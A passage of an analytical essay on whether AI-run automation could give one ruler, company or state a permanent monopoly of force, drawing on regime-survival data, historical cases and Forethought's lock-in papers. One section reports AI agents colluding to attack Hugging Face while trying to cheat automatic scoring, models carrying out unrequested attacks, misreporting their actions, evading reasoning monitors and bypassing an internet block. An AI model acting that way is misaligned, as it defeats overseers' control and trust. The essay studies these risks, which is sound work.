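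| Faster growth | Not by itself, since many people can own a fast-growing economy | Can make one country economically dominant, if it stops others from copying its technology |
| Seizure of a state's forces | Yes, a monopoly of force, which the new ruler can use to take the factories | Only if the country already has a large lead or gains one later |

One country could dominate the others without any one person being in charge of it. If the United States came to produce 99% of world output, thousands of companies might still own its machines and voters might still choose its government. A general who seized the robot army of a country as small as Portugal might rule it absolutely, but he wouldn't have that power over other countries.

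The most plausible way for one person to gain power over the whole world is to seize control of the country that already leads in AI and then use its lead to outgrow the rest of the world. The coup would remove one of the main obstacles to outgrowing other countries, which is that an elected government has to deal with companies that want to sell abroad and citizens who don't want to impoverish friendly democracies. Forethought points out that a group in control of an automated state could block those sales more easily, and might care more about dominance than prosperity.

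The lead could still disappear when technology reached its limits, because the leader would have nothing new to invent and others could catch up. Davidson suggests a country could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. A country with 60% of output might get only 60% of the energy, unless whoever arrived first could take nearly all of it. If that were possible, other countries would have a strong reason to act before it happened.

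## Whether the owner or the state would command the machines

A company that owned every productive machine in its country would still face a government with an army. The fourth premise of the argument for permanence is that whoever controls the machines can keep command of them despite that army. Borretti thinks an owner without an army would lose command of them to the government and end up as powerless as the people the machines replaced.

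### Owners without an army

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes an automated country as a pyramid. Machines at the bottom do all the work, the state at the top keeps order and enforces property rights, and a thin layer of shareholders sits in between. Neither the machines nor the state depends on the shareholders. The old aristocracy at least supplied army officers, but machines will plan wars, run companies and staff ministries. A government that wants missiles can get them from the machines without going through the shareholders.

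Borretti then imagines a war in which the state demands planes and factories. The owners complain and send their AI lawyers to court, but they can't do much else. A government that doesn't let companies have fighter jets won't let them have autonomous weapons either, and people who have lost their jobs to the machines won't fight to protect billionaires. If the state's survival is at stake, it arrests the owners and takes their assets, and the machines keep running under state control. On this view, a monopoly of automation gives its owner no monopoly of force and lasts only as long as the state allows it.

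Wartime governments have taken property from powerful people. In April 1944, the American government seized the retailer Montgomery Ward after its chairman, Sewell Avery, defied the government in a labour dispute, and soldiers carried him out of his office. But the government gave the company back the next year. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he returned the mills.

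The steel owners had no army, but they won because the president obeyed the court. Borretti could reply that the Korean War didn't threaten the existence of the United States. The court objected mainly because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure, so a president with Congress's approval might have kept the mills. Still, the law can protect an unarmed owner as long as the people who command the army obey it.

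### What a state loses when it seizes a factory

States that respect property rights have generally grown richer than states that confiscate property. Borretti agrees, but thinks this is only because wealth has depended on people, who work and invest less if they expect the state to take the results.

Many historical cases support that explanation. During the Russian civil war, the Bolsheviks took peasants' surplus grain, and the peasants planted less. In 1921 the government gave up the seizures and introduced a tax that let peasants sell whatever was left. When Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left and Britain organised a boycott, so Iran owned one of the world's largest refineries but could sell hardly any oil.

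If a company makes a surplus of 100 a year and pays 25 in tax, the state gains money this year by seizing it only if the surplus stays above 25. Workers can push it below that level by leaving or by no longer trying. Machines that work equally well for whoever controls them would preserve nearly all of the surplus, though they wouldn't prevent losses from a boycott.

Even after machines do all the work, people might decide where to invest, because they could be better at judging which new products other people will want. Suppose the state seizes the machines and its officials invest as much as the owners did, but so badly that the surplus stays at 100 for ever. If the state had left the owners alone, its 25 in tax would have grown with the economy. Cumulative tax receipts would overtake the cumulative surplus from seizure after about 80 years at 3% growth, but after only about 15 at 18%,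 the rate in Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation. Fast growth would therefore give a patient government more reason than it has today to leave owners alone, as long as the growth depended on their judgement. A government that is losing a war isn't patient, however. And if machines also chose the investments, the seized economy would grow as fast as before, and the state would get all of the surplus from the first year.

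Borretti is right about a fully automated economy, but until then the state still has a reason to leave the machines with their owners. Investors who expect the state to take the machines as soon as they work will build fewer of them or build them abroad. This protects owners until the state has enough machines to build the rest itself.

An AI company today is more like the Russian farms than the automated factory. A government could copy its models overnight, but the researchers who would have built the next ones could resign. Since leads in AI have so far been short, the copied models would soon be out of date. The company will lose this protection if AI takes over AI research.

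### Whom the machines obey

Borretti assumes that whoever holds legal title to the machines controls them, but a firm that trains, updates and hosts the state's AI systems might control them even if the state legally owns them. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. The Ukrainians had the terminals but couldn't use them there without his agreement.

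Ukraine couldn't send police to Musk's office, but a firm's own government can arrest its executives and take over its data centres. Borretti's companion essay, *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, points out that companies don't rig their factories to blow up if the state nationalises them. An owner could erase an AI model much more easily than demolish a steelworks, but threatening to do so would be useless if the state had a copy. The state can't arrest the owner once he controls its weapons, so it has to notice the danger before it depends on him for its defence.

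The companion essay also gives a rough formula for power, in which a group needs the ability to coordinate and either the means of violence or work that others depend on. By this test, one person who could switch off all the machines would be extremely powerful, since he would control all the work in the country and wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone. Borretti can call the owners powerless only because he assumes that the machines would keep working without them. Much of the disagreement about owners and states therefore depends on whether an owner can stop the machines.

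An owner could also avoid a confrontation with the army by gaining control of the government first, for example by choosing the defence minister. Borretti calls this the crux of the dispute. He thinks the rich have much less political power than people suppose, though he doubts he can convince anyone of it in one essay. Even if he is right about today's billionaires, a company that supplied most of a government's tax revenue, weapons and advice would have far more influence than they do.

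### A company with its own army

The English East India Company had both soldiers and political influence, and it resisted state control. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a trading charter in 1600. It won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and gained the right to collect taxes there in 1765. By a commonly cited estimate, it had about 260,000 soldiers by 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army. Many members of Parliament owned its stock. When the government tried to put the company under appointed commissioners in 1783, the company campaigned against the bill, the king turned peers against it, and the House of Lords rejected it.

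The state absorbed the company anyway, but slowly. In 1773 the company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy, and Parliament took the chance to regulate it. An act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its commercial business in 1833. After much of the company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territories and troops to the Crown in 1858. The company was dissolved in 1874, and its shareholders got twice the face value of their stock.

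The East India Company's huge army gave it little protection against Parliament because the soldiers were in India, months away by sea, while the directors and most of the shareholders were in Britain. An owner whose armed robots guarded his own house would be much harder to regulate. But robots might also be easier for a state to take over than soldiers. When the Crown took over the company's European troops, about 10,000 of them left the service rather than accept the transfer without a new enlistment bonus. Robots built to obey their legal owner would have obeyed the Crown once it owned them.

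Borretti can cite this case as a win for the state, but the state took over the company 85 years after first seriously regulating it. In the meantime, the company conquered much of India. An owner of automated factories might need far less time to become too strong to regulate.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic change its terms for supplying AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic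 dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would ban it from defence work as a "supply chain risk", or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the ban.

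Hegseth could use the ban because he had alternatives. He told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the department would have had to accept its terms, do without AI or take control of the company. A monopoly of automation would therefore give its owner more bargaining power but also give the state a stronger reason to seize his company.

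Even with alternatives, the department couldn't switch at once. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if it was unhelpful. By June the department had completed about two-thirds of the switch, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's lead in AI also helped it. After it announced a new model, Mythos, in April, White House officials discussed working together on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

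Anthropic had much less control over the models it had already delivered. The table compares what a supplier might do at each stage with what the court found about Claude on the department's systems.

| Stage | How a supplier could keep control | Claude at the department |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Make the model refuse some orders, or give it a hidden loyalty | Anthropic trains it, but the department and cloud companies test it before use |
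| Updating | Replace it with a model that behaves differently | Anthropic has to train a whole new model, which goes through the same tests |
| Hosting | Watch how the customer uses it, or switch it off | Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and can't change the model or shut it down |

The restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. But training can still limit what a government does with a model. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The cause was a mistaken choice of model, not a dispute, but the case shows that a supplier's earlier decisions can block an official who is legally entitled to give the order.

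The courts disagreed about how much this matters. In August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a ban under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block work the department considered necessary. Both findings can be true, since a company can lose all access to a model it has delivered and still decide how the next one will behave.

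The appeals court had already refused to suspend the ban in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. That supports Borretti's claim that war strengthens the state's hand against owners. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

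So far, the government has stopped buying from Anthropic but hasn't made it supply a model without the two restrictions. The government also hasn't used the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether a court would let it force a company to retrain a model, or whether the company's engineers would stay to do the work.

### The White House accord

Four days after the September ruling, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight: controls on each company's models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should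 police themselves.

The same administration had spent the year trying to drive one of the accord's signatories out of defence work, so the government doesn't seem to be under the industry's control. It appears to object both to rules for AI companies and to companies setting rules for its army. The accord doesn't settle who would win a conflict between the government and the companies, because neither side has forced the other to do anything.

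The US AI accord does little to help the state prepare to seize the machines. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The Pentagon can test the models it deploys, but the government would depend mostly on the companies and their auditors to find out whose orders the systems running the rest of the economy follow. The state in Borretti's scenario would need that information before it tried to seize them.

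## What "permanent" means and the case that the monopoly could last

Someone who has beaten every rival for control of the machines still has to keep that control. The last two premises of the argument for permanence are that nothing inside his territory and nothing outside it will ever end the monopoly. People who call such a monopoly permanent may mean that it lasts for the rest of a ruler's life, until the sun dies, or anything in between. The hazard rate, the chance that a regime still standing ends within the next year, makes these meanings comparable.

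If the hazard is the same *h* every year, a regime's chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Yearly hazard | Time it has an even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00007% (7 in 10 million) | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% |

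People living under a regime with a 0.1% hazard might well call it permanent, since their grandchildren would probably live under it too. But the regime would almost certainly end within 10,000 years.

Small hazards from separate causes roughly add up. Suppose that each year a regime has a 2% chance of falling to a coup, a 1.5% chance that the ruler himself changes the system, a 1% chance of a successful revolt and a 0.5% chance of foreign conquest, for a total of 5%. Robots that ruled out coups and revolts would cut the total to 2%, which raises the chance of lasting a century from 0.6% to 13%. The regime still wouldn't be permanent. Even if it eliminated every other hazard, a cause that strikes once in 10,000 years on average would give it an even chance of falling within about 7,000 years.

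Uncertainty about the hazard makes very long rule more likely than the average hazard would suggest. Suppose someone thinks robot rule is equally likely to have a hazard of 5% or 0.1% a year. The chance that it lasts a century is the average of the two survival chances, 0.6% and 90%, or about 46%. Averaging the hazards instead gives about 2.6% a year and wrongly puts the chance at 8%. So someone can think robot rule would probably be as fragile as other dictatorships and still have to take seriously the possibility that it lasts very long.

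### How long autocracies have lasted

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years, which corresponds to a steady failure rate of about 5% a year. Monarchies failed least often, at about 2% a year, while military regimes failed at about 13% a year. An owner of robots would probably most resemble what Geddes and colleagues call a personalist dictator, who decides policy and appointments without a party or an officer corps that can restrain him. Military and personalist regimes together lasted a median of only eight years. If robot rule failed at the same steady rate, its chance of lasting a century would be about one in 6,000.

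A fully automated regime probably wouldn't face the same risks as past regimes. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016, finds that regimes most often end in a coup or in a change guided by the incumbents themselves. A coup needs armed people who will disobey, and full automation might leave none. But a ruler can change the system without anyone disobeying, and obedient robots would carry out his reforms too. Historical rates therefore overstate the risk of a coup, but they may be a fair guide to the risk that the ruler changes the system himself.

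The historical record is also too short to show that a hazard is extremely low. The data of Geddes and colleagues cover 4,587 country-years. Even if no regime had ended, the data would only have shown that the hazard was probably below about 0.07% a year, which is still a thousand times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. Anyone who claims that sort of permanence has to argue from how the machines would work.

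### A ruler, a regime and a set of values

A regime can outlast its leader. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the rules, often informal, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences their choices. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle and the regime continued. The average autocratic leader lasted about seven years before someone removed him, half as long as the average regime.

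Unbroken periods of autocracy last even longer, with a median of 23 or 28 years depending on the data set, because more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. In Iran in 1979, for example, clerics replaced the Shah and a new elite replaced the old one, but the country remained an autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of all changes of autocratic leader led to democracy.

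This matters for a monopoly of force because one person can take it from another. If an aide steals the codes and the robots start obeying him, the ruler has fallen, and perhaps the regime has too, but the monopoly survives and nobody outside the palace is freer. In any given year, the monopoly could easily be less likely to end than the rule of whoever holds it.

A regime's values can also outlast the regime, or disappear before it does. China's imperial examinations tested candidates on Confucian texts for most of thirteen centuries, while several dynasties rose and fell. After Mao died in 1976, the Chinese Communist Party kept power but dropped much of what he had wanted to do with it. Ruling forever therefore requires different things from imposing a creed forever, and the case for permanence is stronger for the creed.

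### Why the totalitarian regimes ended

Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the short lives of totalitarian regimes were inherent or accidental, and leans towards accidental. The Nazis fell only because they lost a war that Hitler's own generals had been less eager for than he was. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions of their subjects starved. Their systems softened because of the leaders who came after them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng turned towards markets, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms ran out of control.

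Caplan thinks these successors had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent that comparison by closing its borders, as communist Albania did, but then it learns nothing from abroad and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would avoid both problems because it would have no neighbours, so Caplan considers world government the main political danger. He thinks the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret doubters in the party or medicine that keeps the leader alive. He thinks better surveillance of the public would add little, because the police could already deal with ordinary dissidents and it was people at the top who ended these systems.

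The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits, because the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. This is compatible with Caplan's argument, because most dictators lose power to a rival long before they would die of old age. Stalin had already killed or frightened his rivals, so old age was one of the few dangers he had left. A ruler whose robots never disobey would be more like Stalin than like the average dictator, and would gain more from a longer life.

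Caplan's account of lost faith may apply less well to such a ruler, because an owner who needs nothing from his subjects has little reason to care what they believe. The account concerns regimes that try to remake human nature and need true believers to do it. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which only want to stay in charge, suffer much less from comparison with the outside world and have proved quite durable.

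Caplan puts a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and then lasting for at least another thousand. His figure is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, it is 3% if parents control the screening's use and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

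Caplan calls these numbers guesswork, and they aren't based on a model or data set. For a single world government to have a 25% chance of turning totalitarian and then lasting a thousand years, the regime's average risk of ending could be at most about 0.14% a year, even if the government were certain to turn totalitarian. That is about a thirty-fifth of the rate for autocracies since 1946. Removing both the outside world and the succession problem might reduce the risk that much, but nobody has seen it happen. Caplan also gives AI little weight in these figures, because he doubts that whoever made a breakthrough in it could keep the technology to themselves long enough to take over the world. A reader who finds that more plausible than he did should probably go above 5%.

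### What lock-in means

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence will make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

By their definition, an event locks in a feature of the world if people had good reason beforehand to be uncertain how it would turn out in the long run, and have much less reason afterwards. Toby Ord's definition instead requires that the key features of a civilisation become almost impossible to change. They prefer their own because a ruler might be able to change his laws and still be certain never to do it.

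Lock-in is different from a low hazard. Human extinction would lock in a great deal but leave no regime. A dictatorship with a hazard of 0.1% could rule for centuries and lock in nothing, if the world after its fall were as open as before. The hazard rate is the better test of whether a monopoly of force is permanent, since the claim is that the monopoly itself continues, but lock-in better shows whether it would matter to people a million years from now.

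Finnveden and colleagues list four things that made past governments unstable and explain why each might stop mattering.

| Source of instability | An example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spain and its local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government or something similar |
| Ageing and death | Stalin's and Mao's successors changed course | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI systems that don't age |
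| Technology that favours new values | Printing helped Protestantism spread | An end to major inventions, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or stand aside | Automated forces, and far more of them than any rebels have |

### Keeping the machines' aims fixed

Taking away all four would achieve little if the machines' own aims wandered. Much of *AGI and Lock-in* is about how to prevent that.

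A founder would start by storing his aims in a form that people or other machines can question. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about gene editing, but a founder could spend months explaining his wishes to an AI system, work through hundreds of hard cases with it, and save the result.

Copying protects the saved version from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of containing an error by the next inspection. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%, and with nine it is about one in 80 million. Error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability much more efficiently. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a fire could damage every copy in a building, so the founder has to keep the copies on different continents and eventually on different planets.

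Perfect copying doesn't stop a system from changing its aims while working exactly as designed. For example, an AI system that commands the robot police in a distant province has to learn about the province to do its job, and after ten years what it has learned may have changed its aims. The institution could reset it every month to a state that other systems had thoroughly tested. If the job needed more than a month's experience, systems with less exposure to the province could supervise it, inspect its internal workings, and put it through simulated crises that it couldn't tell from real ones.

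For a hard decision, such as whether to fire on a crowd in circumstances the founder never discussed, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original system. The copy would need a briefing, which can mislead, so the institution could start several copies, give them the facts in different orders, and let them argue. If the answer depended on the order, something would be wrong. Routine decisions could go to a majority vote among systems with slightly different histories. This cancels out random drift but doesn't correct a flaw that all the systems share.

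If some argument reliably made loyal systems change their judgement, the institution could keep all its systems away from that argument. A very cautious institution could ban philosophy, or halt all technical progress so that no unfamiliar questions came up. Halting progress would make stability easier at first, but the institution might then be unable to leave Earth before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable in one or two billion years.

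Finnveden and colleagues consider the argument about copying solid. They are less sure that anyone can make AI systems loyal and keep them loyal. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for a few million years on Earth, because a society could last that long without changing at all. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if it met no aliens. In 2023 these devices were proposals, and evidence on whether they work has to come from tests of actual AI systems.

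### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, which lets it watch everyone who might become a threat. As an extreme case, Finnveden and colleagues imagine a separate AI system watching each person all day. They estimated in 2022 that chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper every decade, and even at the slowest of those rates, the annual cost would fall below $20 trillion after twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping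 into space.

The argument relies heavily on this assumption, which takes premise 3 as true for the whole world and leaves aliens as the only outsiders relevant to premise 6. A general who has captured only one country's robots doesn't meet the assumption.

*AGI and Lock-in* is also about what a sufficiently powerful group could do if it wanted to, and mostly leaves aside whether any group would want to. It is a good reply to the argument that a permanent regime is impossible because all past regimes have fallen, but it doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build one.

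### From ten years to a million

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts.

One way to make the monopoly last is a constitution that AI enforces. A government would train an AI system to uphold the constitution, make the police and military robots defer to it, and reload the original system from time to time to check that later systems still complied. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle disputes about the US Constitution. A single country could do it without ruling the world. Two countries could also bind each other with a treaty that both sides' robots enforced, if each could verify how the other's robots worked.

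A ruler could also make the monopoly last by becoming immortal. MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin uploads his mind to a computer and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would solve the problem of succession, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that the copies could still end up in conflict, because people's goals are partly about themselves. An AI system built to serve Stalin's aims, with no ambitions of its own, would suit him better.

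He could also design his successors. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose what those systems want. With enough progress in biology, parents or governments might also choose children's preferences. A ruler whose subjects all sincerely approved of him wouldn't need to spy on them and would hardly need a monopoly of force.

No ruler would have to arrange all this in advance. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for leaders who can expect to hold power for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. The hazard rate keeps falling as they do this. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and every stage carries a 10% risk of collapse. The chance of surviving seventeen stages, or about 1.3 million years, is then 17%. If the hazard had stayed at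 its first-decade level of about 1% a year, the chance would be practically zero.

Even so, a regime that faces a 10% risk at every stage is certain to fall eventually. It has a chance of lasting for ever only if all its future risks add up to a finite total, so they must shrink fast enough. If the risk also halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. Nearly all of the danger then comes in the first few decades, when the ruler has the fewest of these devices working and his opponents are strongest.

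Rulers would have plenty of reason to try to make their monopoly last. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators went into exile, went to prison or died after losing power, so even a ruler who didn't care about his legacy would have reason to want ten more years in power. The longer he could expect to live, the more he would value those years.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The estimate measures how much of the future will be settled, for good or bad. A durable world democracy would contribute to it as much as a durable tyranny, so it can't be converted into a probability of permanent dictatorship. The estimate is his own judgement, supported partly by forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which gave human-level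 AI a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Those forecasts cover only when the technology will exist. The rest of his support is his argument that people in power will want to use it.

A ruler who did want to use the machines would have to decide whether they should obey his current orders or his original instructions. If they obey his current orders, he could still change his mind, hand over power, or be talked into reform by an adviser. Incumbents have often changed their own systems. To prevent this, he would have to build machines that refuse his later orders. The machines would then be in control instead of him, so the most durable form of the monopoly would no longer belong to any person.

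## What could end the monopoly from within

A ruler who builds machines that will refuse his later orders gives up control deliberately, but he could also lose it unintentionally. The fifth premise, that nothing inside the territory ends the monopoly, could fail in four ways: the machines could disobey, people close to the ruler could turn on him, he could die without a safe successor, or he could make a fatal mistake because nobody told him the truth.

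### Machines that stop obeying

In 1989 the Chinese government could replace a general who refused to march on Beijing, but an owner who has dismissed all his human soldiers has nobody to call on if the machines stop obeying. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this problem more generally at a conference in November 2026, asking, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

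AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, exceeded their authority many times in 2026. In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of them hacking exercises and meant each one to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the exercises were impossible to solve as set, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. More than 90% of the agents using the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, although they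 acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. OpenAI didn't notice anything suspicious until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

These agents had much less trouble acting together than officers planning a mutiny usually do. One reason may be that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators didn't look into this.

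In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, newer models also overstepped more often. In simulated hacking tasks, GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). Astra sometimes did so even when explicitly told to leave everything else alone. But the institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have recognised that the targets weren't real.

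In late September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had gone ahead without permission in internal tests and misreported what it had done. OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An owner of robot police would have the same problem. To be of any use against a determined crowd, his robots couldn't give up whenever they were unsure of their orders, but if they never gave up, they might do things he didn't order.

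None of this shows that AI agents want to overthrow anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying too hard to pass an exercise, which is closer to indiscipline than to mutiny. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents that planned to falsify their records wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse, or how training had produced the behaviour.

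The incidents are an even weaker guide to future systems. An owner with no competitors could spend ten years testing a model before arming it, whereas OpenAI was racing other companies. But later models may also get better at hiding what they do. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some of them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has asked an outside group, Apollo Research, to assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers. So whether even existing models could do this was still an open question in November 2026.

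OpenAI regained control each time, which supports the case for permanence. When an agent in training got around a block on internet access on 20 September, monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and it has since built a system that can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). OpenAI could manage without those models, but a ruler who switched off his robot police for 11 days would have no police unless he kept an older generation of robots in reserve that didn't have the same fault.

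*AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, goes further and argues that loyal machines are probably achievable with enough time and effort. According to the paper, developers could likely design an AI system to care only about its assigned goal, whereas nearly every soldier also cares about survival and status. Testing, resets and supervision would help keep that goal fixed. But the paper concedes that people currently understand advanced AI less well than they understand one another. It also warns that if developers never learn to make AI loyal and keep building more capable systems, AI systems with aims that nobody chose would probably end up ruling.

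If the machines took power from their owner, no one else would be freed, since the machines would still have a monopoly of force. Their disobedience would help the population only if they stopped working, fought one another, or happened to side with the people.

### When every machine fails at once

Suppose five AI controllers vote on each use of force, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong with probability

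10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If the five are identical copies that make the same mistakes, they are all wrong together 10% of the time, so voting does not reduce the error rate.

Real controllers would probably be somewhere in between. Suppose that 2% of the time a shared flaw makes all five fail together, and that their other errors are independent. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 2.5% of the time, nearly three times as often as with full independence. Using a hundred controllers instead of five would only lower this to 2%, because the shared flaw would still make them all fail together.

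A uniform army has the same weakness. Suppose a ruler has ten robot brigades, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and he loses power if at least six fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in five billion a year. If all ten run the same software and fail together, the chance is 1% a year, which gives him a 37% chance of lasting a century.

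Large shared failures have already happened by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. After technical problems hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November 2026, the American homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations instead pointed to a capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. A ruler whose robots stopped responding would also have to work out whether the cause was a bug or a rebellion, possibly without the computers he would normally use to investigate.

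A ruler could make it less likely that all his AI controllers fail together by using several designs from separate teams. If each design has a 10% chance of being wrong, five independent controllers are much less likely than five copies to all fail, but the chance that at least one is wrong rises from 10% to 41%. The others can outvote one bad controller if all five vote on each decision, but if each commands its own brigade, a bad one could start a small civil war. A ruler who cared mostly about permanence would probably accept that risk, because the other four brigades could defeat the rogue one.

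Separate designs may also share more flaws than their owner expects. About 95% of the agents in the July attack were copies of one experimental model, and the rest were copies of a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models from one company aren't a fair test of diversity, but companies that train on similar data with similar methods could easily produce models with similar faults.

A shared failure would give the population an opportunity only if it lasted long enough for people to notice and organise. If the robots stopped for an hour at night, most people would sleep through it. People would need to know that the machines had stopped and wouldn't start again the next morning.

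### The people with the keys

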